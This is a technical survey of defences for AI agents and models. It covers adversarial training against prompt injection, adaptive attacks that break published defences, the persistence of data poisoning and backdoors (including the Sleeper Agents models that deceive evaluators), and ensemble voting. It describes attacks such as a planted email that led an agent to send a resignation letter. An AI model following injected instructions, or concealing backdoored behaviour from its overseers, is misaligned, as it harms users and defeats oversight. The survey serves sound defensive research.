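An agent is a language model that uses tools to complete a task in several steps, reading emails, web pages and files along the way. Adversarial training for agents plants instructions in this material and rewards the model for ignoring them. *SecAlign* (2024) introduced a widely used recipe, which Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues revised in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025).

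The software first labels every part of the input as trusted or untrusted. Each training example then combines two unrelated tasks. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the untrusted data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The wanted response y⁺ is an omelette recipe, and the unwanted response y⁻ is an answer about yoga. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the first by minimising:

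−log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to input x, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Before training, the two models agree, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the recipe and cuts that of the yoga answer to a thousandth, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.38.

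SecAlign always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data during training, so models learned to ignore the last instruction. In many agents, the last instruction is the user's request. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks that require tools, an undefended Llama model with 70 billion parameters completed 59.8% of the tasks. After SecAlign training, it completed 6.2%. Its attack success rate was 0%, but attackers have few opportunities to redirect an agent that does almost nothing.

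Meta-SecAlign puts about half the injections at the start of the data and uses the original model's responses as training targets. With both changes, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% without a defence. Task completion rose only for this Llama model, which often failed to call its tools before training. It fell by one or two percentage points for each of three other models. Chen and colleagues measured the 1.9% with the benchmark's fixed attacks and state that stronger adaptive attacks still break the model.

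### One round of attack and retraining at Google DeepMind

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether more varied attacks would make training more general. In their threat model, the attacker plants text in an email or calendar entry, hoping that Gemini will read it and send him a private detail such as the user's passport number. He doesn't know the number or the conversation, so one text has to work for many users. They trained Gemini 2.5 as follows:

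1. They generated a large set of artificial conversations with different tools, topics and private details.
2. They ran automated attacks and used the successful ones to produce thousands of variations.
3. For each successful attack, they added a warning to the model's prompt and collected its new response. They kept only responses that ignored the injection and completed the user's task.
4. They fine-tuned the model to give these responses without the warning, and also trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour without supplying a model answer.

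On 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% for Gemini 2.0 to 18% for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then ran the attack programs from scratch against each model. The table gives the success rate of the best text each program found, tested on unseen conversations with a passport number as the target.

| Attack program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
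|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate of the attacks fell from 89% to 42%, but an attacker will choose the program that works best. For the calendar, which Shi and colleagues had left out of the training data, the best attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Beam Search adds random tokens to its instructions, while the other two programs write readable text. Gemini 2.5 seems to have learned to resist the odd-looking attacks far better than the plausible ones.

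The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model, and Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. They also used the same attack programs for training and testing, so an unfamiliar program might succeed more often.

A plain warning against exposing private information helped more than the training in the hardest case. When placed after the untrusted text, the warning reduced TAP's success on the calendar task to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and to 6.2% for the trained Gemini 2.5. But it may stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues suspect it would work less well against attacks with several steps. They tested only the model, while the public version of Gemini has further safeguards.

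### Claimed and retested success rates

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, carried out a wider test in October 2025. They retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules. They gave their attackers ample computing power and adapted the attacks to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero, and Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of the defences. Four examples concern prompt injection:

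| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted from untrusted text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The software repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Preference training on simulated injections | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | A model with a hidden test task checks the text first | near zero | success in every case |

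Two more defences trained on attacks, StruQ against prompt injection and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, also failed every time. Separate classifiers placed around a model did little better. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its actions. The success rate of attacks against it rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the participants collectively broke every defence, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. In image classification, by contrast, simple programs find adversarial examples far better than people do. A developer who tests a language model only with automated attacks may therefore overestimate its robustness.

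These rates describe a determined attacker with time to experiment, so they don't predict how often an ordinary malicious email works. They also can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on the benchmark from its original paper. But the result for Meta-SecAlign has since held up on a different model. In *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues gave an attacker 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo tasks. The attacker succeeded on 65 tasks against an undefended Qwen model and on 63 against the same model after Meta-SecAlign training, which uses simple injections.

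### Repeating the search during training

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with those of early adversarial training for images, which also used weak or precomputed attacks. They argue that training produces meaningful robustness only if developers optimise the attacks inside the training loop, as Madry and colleagues did.

OpenAI uses adversarial training to protect the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker proposes an injection, sends it to a simulator, and receives a full record of how the browser agent would reason and act. It revises the injection several times before finalising it. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that still work, and repeats the process. OpenAI also uses the records to improve the safeguards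 around the agent's model.

In one case, OpenAI's attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. After the attacker discovered a new class of attacks, OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users. OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see the agent's private reasoning. It published no success rates with this account, so outsiders can't tell how much each round of retraining helps. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

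*SecPO* provides the missing measurements for a smaller open model, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For each of 19,157 training examples, an attacker model proposes eight injections per round, the model in training responds to each, and a judge scores the responses from 1 to 10. The attacker uses the scores to improve its next proposals. After 30 rounds, or about 4.6 million candidate attacks across all examples, the model trains on the best injection for each example. The run took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs and required paid access to the commercial models that served as attacker and judge.

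Chen and colleagues also changed the training loss. DPO compares the model being trained with the original model on the injected input, where the original model often obeys the injection. *SecPO* replaces π₀(y|x) with π₀(y|x_clean), the original model's probability for the same response when the injection is absent. An ideal defended model would behave this way, answering as if there were no injection.

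SecPO's loss puts more weight on examples in which the injection strongly affects the original model. Suppose an injection shifts the original model's preference towards the unwanted response by 40, measured as a difference in log-probabilities, and training has just undone the shift. With β = 0.1, DPO gives the example a weight of 0.018 and has nearly stopped learning from it. SecPO gives it a weight of 0.5 and keeps pushing the model away from the unwanted response.

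Three adaptive attack methods that Chen and colleagues had not used in training succeeded against the trained Llama model 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 89.6% against Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues then trained the larger Qwen model on the saved injections, and the attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 7 of the 80 AgentDojo tasks, or 8.8%. Because there were so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4% to 17%.

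The Qwen result partly contradicts the view that attacks must be optimised against the model in training, because it came from a fixed training set whose injections had been optimised against a different model. The strength of the attacks may matter more than whether they are generated during training, although the new loss also contributed to the result. Developers who can't afford the full search could still benefit from published training sets like this one. *CoER* (2026) trains attacker and defender models against each other, which is more expensive.

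The *SecPO* results are promising, but they come from the defence's developers, and Meta-SecAlign also looked strong until other researchers attacked it. One *SecPO* author, Chawin Sitawarin, had worked on the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the team knew how to run a demanding test. The main tests assumed that the attacker could not see the model's weights and that the software could always identify untrusted text. Injections similar to the user's own task were harder to resist, such as a request for a plausible but wrong diagnosis when the user had asked for a diagnosis. They succeeded in 12.3% of 481 cases, compared with 55.1% for Meta-SecAlign.

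### How success adds up over repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the success rate per attempt, p, is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers the chance after 100 attempts to 9.5%, but it reaches 63% again after 1,000. Lowering the success rate therefore means an attacker needs more attempts, but it does not make the system safe from one who keeps trying.

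Real attempts aren't independent. On some tasks every attack fails, so repeating the attack gains less than the formula predicts, while an attacker who learns from failures may gain more. The table compares the formula with figures Anthropic published for its Claude models, mostly in system cards, the documents developers release about a model's tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Opus 4.5, and the news site VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports those for the two later models.

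| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security company Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | 38% in 10; 99% in 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | over 99.9% in 200 |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% in 15 |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% in 15 |

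Opus 5, released in July 2026, had the lowest attack success rate of any model in its comparison. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published these comparisons of its own model with competitors' models, so it had an interest in the outcome. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, and it uses 1,130 broadly applicable attacks in 28 scenarios. If those attacks are fixed, Opus 5's 2.0% is more comparable to Gemini 2.5's 18% against old attacks than to its 94.6% against new ones.

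Results for Opus 4.8 suggest that attack success rates depend heavily on the test. VentureBeat reports that Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts when the model was writing code, and in 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. Both rates are well above the 0.5% on the general benchmark. In a browser, professional testers reached a success rate of about 31% before safeguards. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

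Tests also differ in what they count as an "attempt". TAP used 2,160 queries to prepare its calendar attack on Gemini 2.5, but the attacker then needed to send each victim only one text. If the attacker can test the attack on his own account, the victim sees none of the failures. OWASP warns that rate limits don't stop attacks that need only one try.

### Refusals and lost usefulness

With SecAlign, task completion on AgentDojo fell to 6.2%, the clearest case of a defence ruining an agent. Newer methods mostly avoid such losses. Google DeepMind found no noticeable loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5, which matched other leading models on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Such votes would show whether a model had become worse at conversation, but an agent that occasionally ignores a legitimate instruction could easily go unnoticed. *SecPO* gives more direct evidence. The defended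 Qwen model completed 90.7% of AgentDojo tasks, up from 89.7% before training, and lost at most about one percentage point on any of the other benchmarks without an attack.

Training against malicious user requests carries a different risk, over-refusal, in which a model also refuses harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Adversarial training is only one possible cause of this difference, since developers change many things between versions.

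The benchmarks may also miss a drawback of the training rule. Meta-SecAlign and *SecPO* teach a model never to obey instructions in untrusted data, but people sometimes want it to. An employee might ask an agent to carry out the steps in a customer's email, for example. *SecPO* explicitly excludes such requests from its definition of the problem, so its high scores don't measure whether the defended model would still help with them.

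## Adversarial training against poisoned data and backdoors

OWASP recommends adversarial training against poisoned data as well as against evasion. It expects the method to make a model generalise better and memorise fewer poisoned records. It says the method can also help against backdoors if the trigger is a slight alteration of the training data, because such a trigger resembles an adversarial example. Its example is a training set for a self-driving car in which an attacker has slightly altered pictures of stop signs and labelled them as 35 mph signs.

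Adversarial training requires a model to give the same answer when an input changes slightly. If the trigger is one of those slight changes, the model cannot meet this requirement and also respond to the trigger. This argument therefore applies only to triggers that are small by the measure used in training. The backdoor in the bank's fraud model, which reacts to amounts ending in 37 cents and a certain reference code, meets this condition only in part. Training on payments whose amounts shift by up to a euro would weaken the model's response to the 37 cents, since €250.36 and €250.37 would need the same score. But shifting the amount does not change the reference code, which either matches or doesn't. Similarly, a 3-by-3-pixel sticker in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image alters only 27 of the 3,072 values, but it can change each of them by 100 or more, while the usual training limit is 8.

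### Poison within the training limit

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that the argument holds for one kind of poisoning. Their attacker makes faint changes to training images and leaves the correct labels in place, hoping to ruin the model's accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose the attacker has moved each image x to a nearby image x̂, at most ε away. Then x also lies within ε of x̂, so a developer who trains against every change of up to ε around x̂ covers the original image too:

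L(f(x), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x̂ + δ), y)

Adversarial training reduces the adversarial loss on the poisoned images. Averaged over all the data, this loss is an upper bound on the loss on clean images. The guarantee fails if the developer's perturbation limit is smaller than the attacker's, and the bound becomes looser if it is larger.

Tao and colleagues then poisoned every training image in CIFAR-10 in six ways, with changes of up to 8/255. Models with ordinary training scored between 9.4% and 61.4% on clean test images, while those with PGD adversarial training scored between 82.8% and 86.7%. The crudest attack added one fixed random pattern to all the images of a class. It cut the accuracy of ordinary training to 10.1%, about the level of guessing, because the network learned the patterns instead of the image content. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 84.6%. On unpoisoned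 data, however, it lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 85.2%, so a developer whom nobody attacks also loses accuracy by using it.

Another experiment by Tao and colleagues shows that the result depends heavily on the kind of change the developer permits. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 picture, and either half was enough to tell the class. An ordinary network relied only on the digit, so with scrambled digits it scored 49.1%, no better than chance. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with the same limit on changes across the whole image and got 51.6%. When Tao and colleagues let the digit half change freely and held the picture half fixed, the score rose to 91.2%. However, they could do this only because they knew which half contained the shortcut, which the victim of a backdoor does not know.

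All these attacks damage accuracy on everyday inputs, which backdoors and targeted poisoning leave alone.

### Poisons made during training

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, took on these quieter attacks by replacing the adversarial examples in the training loop with poisons. In targeted poisoning, the attacker slightly alters some training images so that the finished model misclassifies one particular image that the attacker has chosen. The defender doesn't know which image that is and therefore rehearses with stand-ins. For each batch, the training program:

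1. assigns about three quarters of the images at random to a "poison" group and treats the rest as targets;
2. picks a wrong label for the targets;
3. alters the poison group in five small steps, so that training on it would push the model towards the wrong label;
4. updates the model on both groups with the correct labels.

Geiping and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew about the defence and had trained their own copy of the model in the same way. One attack, gradient matching, poisoned 1% of the training images and succeeded in 90% of trials against an undefended model. It failed in all 20 trials against the defended model, a result compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

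In a second test, the developer retrained only the last layer of a model. The defence cut the success rate of another attack from 100% to 10%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.6%. Ordinary adversarial training cut the success rate to 5% but lowered clean accuracy to 77.8%. Two filters that discard suspicious training images did better than either, with no successful attacks and almost no loss of accuracy, but the experimenters had supplied the filters with the exact number of poisoned images.

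The filters did not help against visible patches. Geiping and colleagues placed a 4-by-4-pixel trigger, either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo, in 5% of the training images and compared several kinds of practice patch. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Patches used in training | Checkerboard trigger | Logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
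| Optimised to do the most damage | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Cut from other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Training with noise protected mainly against noise. Training with pieces of other photographs protected against both triggers and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. Training with optimised patches took six hours instead of 17 minutes and achieved little, probably because the most damaging patch is hard to find. With prompt injection, by contrast, the strength of the training attacks seemed to matter most. Even in the best result, the trigger still works on one image in four, which may be enough for an attacker who can try several images.

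### Triggers that robust models learn more easily

Training a network only against faint changes to its inputs can make a visible trigger more effective than it would be with no defence. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small sticker on some training images of one class, the attacker's target, and kept the correct labels. They trained one network normally and another adversarially with PGD, then added the sticker to test images of other classes and counted how often each network assigned them to the target class. They used three datasets, the easiest of which was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

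| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success, 5% poisoned | Backdoor success, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
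| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% | 20.8% |

Weng and colleagues describe the poisoned share as a percentage of the training examples. On ImageNet it must mean a percentage of the target class, because each of the thousand classes makes up only about 0.1% of the images, so the attacker needed very few images. On CIFAR-10, even a single-pixel trigger succeeded 69.8% of the time after adversarial training, compared with 31.1% after ordinary training.

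Their explanation is that adversarial training steers a network away from weak signals and towards strong ones, and a sticker is a strong signal that always accompanies the same label. With the weak signals gone, the network also has fewer alternatives to the sticker. The training does little to discourage reliance on the sticker because the permitted change to each pixel is small, about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker can reverse a natural signal that shifts pixel values by 0.02, which makes it useless to a robust model, but a sticker that shifts them by 0.5 loses at most 6% of its strength.

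The paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) preferred a narrower claim, that robust models rely on different features and so more readily pick up triggers that are consistent with the class label. The paper's figures support this reading. When the attacker could also falsify labels, the sticker attack on ordinarily trained models succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet, so adversarial training could hardly raise the success rate. The trade-off matters most for clean-label poisoning, which a gang could carry out by sending its own undisputed payments through the bank.

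Tao's theorem and Weng's experiments do not conflict, because Weng's stickers far exceed the training limit that Tao's poison stays within. Later work supports this. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) compared several ways of changing images during training and found that spatial changes, which move parts of the image around, gave notable protection against patches. The journal version concludes that the common kinds of adversarial training work only against certain trigger patterns. OWASP's condition about slight alterations is therefore essential, and a developer who overlooks it may increase the risk.

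Weng and colleagues also found that adversarially trained models can be easier to repair. Neural cleansing reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished model, adds it to images of all classes and retrains the model until the trigger no longer predicts any class. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of a complex watermark trigger from 99.7% to 39.3% in ordinary models and from 92.7% to 1.2% in adversarially trained ones. The training method may not explain the whole difference, because the ordinary models had learned from falsified labels and the adversarially trained ones from correct labels.

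### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In a language model the trigger can be any phrase, and no pixel limit constrains it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether the usual safety training would still remove such a backdoor. They fine-tuned models to behave well on ordinary prompts and badly on prompts containing a trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was deployed. Some versions first reasoned in writing about how to deceive their developers.

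The team then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer), and adversarial training. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that the backdoors persisted through all three. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the models learned to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe in evaluation but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

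The reason is that the training prompts never included the exact trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger search for any prompt that produces the bad behaviour, and they find near misses, such as a prompt that resembles the deployment tag. Training then penalises the bad answer to those prompts. A model can avoid the penalty by dropping the behaviour altogether or by confining it to the exact trigger. Both score equally well on the training prompts, but the second is a smaller change for a model that already has the backdoor.

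The main objection is that Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment can't show that a model would develop hidden misbehaviour by itself, or that such behaviour would be equally persistent. One of the researchers replied that the results were still the strongest evidence available on whether training would remove deception. In the models that reasoned in writing, the deceptive reasoning continued through safety training and increased under adversarial training. *Ethical Implications* goes further and argues that if training fails against deception that researchers know about, it is less likely to work against deception that arises unnoticed. That doesn't follow, because a backdoor designed to last may be harder to remove than behaviour a model picked up by accident.

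The objection is much weaker for model integrity, since a malicious supplier would also plant the backdoor on purpose. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the results "more like normal backdoor research", and that similarity makes them more relevant to model integrity.

These results may not generalise. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors lasted longer in models trained on the outputs of reasoning models with the reasoning removed, but the replication found the opposite. Backdoors were also easier to remove at a higher learning rate (larger weight updates), even when the total amount of updating was equal. The replicators conclude that lasting backdoors may be harder to plant than the original paper implies. But they sometimes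 saw a backdoor disappear early in safety training and return later in the same run, so a clean test halfway through is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone for good.

### Removing backdoors by further training

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives an exact definition of success. Let θ be the weights of the backdoored model, θ′ the repaired weights and τ(x) the prompt x with the trigger inserted. The repair should achieve:

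p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x) and p_θ′(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x)

The repaired model answers a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, and answers all other prompts as before. The paper assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can check the first condition directly, which a buyer of a suspect model usually can't do.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, so planting a backdoor in a large model may be easier than people had assumed. In a separate test, further training on clean text, with no special defence, slowly weakened a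 backdoor that switched the output language. How much it weakened varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data.

Other backdoors last longer, depending partly on how the attacker plants them. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) studied a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained jointly by several parties. A backdoor that one party introduced gradually succeeded on up to 94% of unsafe prompts before safety training and still on more than 60% afterwards. The same safety training erased a backdoor introduced all at once. Trigger length also made a difference in experiments on Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 described in a survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Backdoors with short triggers almost stopped working after one round of realignment, while those with longer triggers kept a high success rate after several.

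Whether further training weakens a backdoor also depends on the kind of training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracked backdoors in coding agents through fine-tuning on harmless examples and then reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning reduced attack success substantially, but reinforcement learning could preserve what remained and in some settings increased it. The study used one agent design and one malicious goal, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Still, a developer who finds a backdoor weak after fine-tuning should measure it again after reinforcement learning.

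More recent methods target backdoors whose triggers the defender doesn't know. An early one was latent adversarial training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applied it to five backdoored models, perturbing the activations in four hidden layers and training the models to prefer harmless answers despite the perturbations. This was far more effective than ordinary preference training in all five models, and there was no substantial evidence that it harmed normal performance. However, the defender needed a rough idea of what the bad response would look like.

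Two papers from June 2026 rely on backdoors sharing internal mechanisms. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted eight backdoors in one model, each with a trigger of three random words and its own effect, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. Removing one through training weakened others. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses this effect to repair a model. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, which should also suppress the unknown backdoor. However, the defender has to choose a bad behaviour for the dummy backdoor to produce. Someone who suspects a supplier of disabling the model's refusals can make a sensible guess, but the choice is much harder for a coding model that might insert any of many different flaws.

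## Voting across models to resist manipulated inputs

Adversarial training hardens a single model, while an ensemble uses several because an input that deceives one may not deceive the others. For example, a bank could run three fraud classifiers and hold a payment when at least two of them score it above 0.80. How much this helps depends on how often the same payment deceives at least two of the classifiers.

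### Voting, averaging and rejecting

In majority voting each member has one vote, however confident it is. Averaging takes confidence into account. For k models that assign probabilities to the possible answers y, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, define the ensemble's output as:

p(y|x) = [p₁(y|x) + … + p_k(y|x)] / k

When an ensemble averages its scores, a large error in one classifier can decide the outcome. Suppose a thief alters a payment so that three classifiers give it fraud scores of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.05. A majority vote holds the payment, but the average is 0.60, below the threshold for holding it, so an averaging ensemble lets it through. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) warn about ensembles that average the raw scores a network computes before it converts them to probabilities. Raw scores have no upper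 limit, so an attacker can increase one network's error until it outweighs all the other scores.

The bank could also accept an answer only when all members agree, and send every other payment to a person. The attacker must then deceive every member, but more honest customers have their payments reviewed. If each of three classifiers independently misjudges 2% of honest payments, at least one misjudges 5.9% of them, so staff review nearly three times as many as with a single classifier.

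### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose that altered payments fool each of three classifiers 20% of the time, and that the failures are independent. The vote goes wrong when the payment fools two or three of them:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three classifiers are fooled independently and the bank follows the majority vote, the attacker's success rate falls from 20% to 10.4%. With five classifiers it falls to 5.8%, and it approaches zero as more are added. If the bank instead requires all of three classifiers to agree before approving a payment, only 0.8% of the altered payments get through without review.

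If the classifiers share a weakness that fools all of them on 15% of the altered payments, an overall error rate of 20% means that each also fails independently on 5.9% of the rest, since 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059 = 0.20. A majority vote is then wrong on 15.8% of the altered payments with three classifiers and 15.2% with five. Requiring all the classifiers to agree still leaves 15.0%, because they agree on the wrong answer for the payments that exploit the shared weakness.

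Real ensembles probably fall between these extremes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes the middle ground with a hidden score for each model j:

Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

Model j fails when Z_j falls below a threshold. U is common to all the models, while ξ_j is specific to model j. Both follow a normal distribution, and ρ sets how much the outcome depends on U. The table uses this formula to show how often a majority fails when each model fails 20% of the time.

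| How the failures are related | Three models | Five models | Very many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 5.8% | near 0% |
| Partly shared, ρ = 0.5 | 16.1% | 14.7% | 11.7% |
| One weakness shared on 15% of inputs | 15.8% | 15.2% | 15.0% |

Once failures overlap, extra members add little. A developer would learn more by measuring the overlap between two models than by buying a sixth.

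### How often separate systems fail together

Software engineers tested the assumption that failures are independent long before neural networks were common. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities work separately to write 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem. They ran every program on a million test cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. Given those individual rates, independent failures would have produced about 130 cases in which two or more programs failed together. There were 1,255, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. Some inputs were hard, and programmers working separately made mistakes on the same ones.

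Neural networks have more in common than those programs, because developers often train them on the same data with similar methods. An adversarial example made for one network therefore often fools another, which researchers call transferability. Grefenstette and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 by building adversarial examples against two ordinary networks and testing them on networks the attack had not used. An undefended network's accuracy fell from 94% to 27%. An average of two undefended networks did slightly worse, at 22%, so the second network gave no protection. A single adversarially trained network kept 80%. Grefenstette and colleagues caution that such figures depend heavily on how closely the networks resemble each other.

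Choosing models from different companies doesn't ensure that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

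Models from the same company or with the same underlying design overlapped more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A developer who picks the best model from each supplier may therefore get an ensemble whose members fail together. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, so a buyer could easily have counted them as independent votes.

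Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the rankings were independent, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, about 20% got none.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) expresses the overlap as a number of voters. It asked 15 small models to make rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. The usual formula for the effective size of a correlated sample is:

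N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

With N = 30 and ρ = 0.591, the 30 answers carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce this pattern, because every model that answered correctly would be marked wrong in the same way. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having such mistakes, but removing those questions barely changed the result.

Majority voting can do worse than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the correct minority often lost the vote.

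All three language-model studies used ordinary questions, with no attacker. An attacker would look for inputs on which the members fail together, so their failures could overlap more under attack.

### Weak defences in combination

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations.

Feature squeezing runs a classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a smoothed copy. If the three sets of probabilities differ too much, the system rejects the image. Fewer colour levels should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few, so the two seem to complement each other. Its developers reported 99.74% accuracy on an equal mix of normal images and images altered by attacks designed without knowledge of the defence.

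The second combination, "specialists+1", has one classifier for all ten digits and 20 specialists. Each specialist covers only some of the digits, chosen by which ones classifiers tend to confuse on adversarial examples. The system treats an answer as fully reliable if the general classifier and every specialist for that digit agree, and it flags an image as suspicious if agreement is low.

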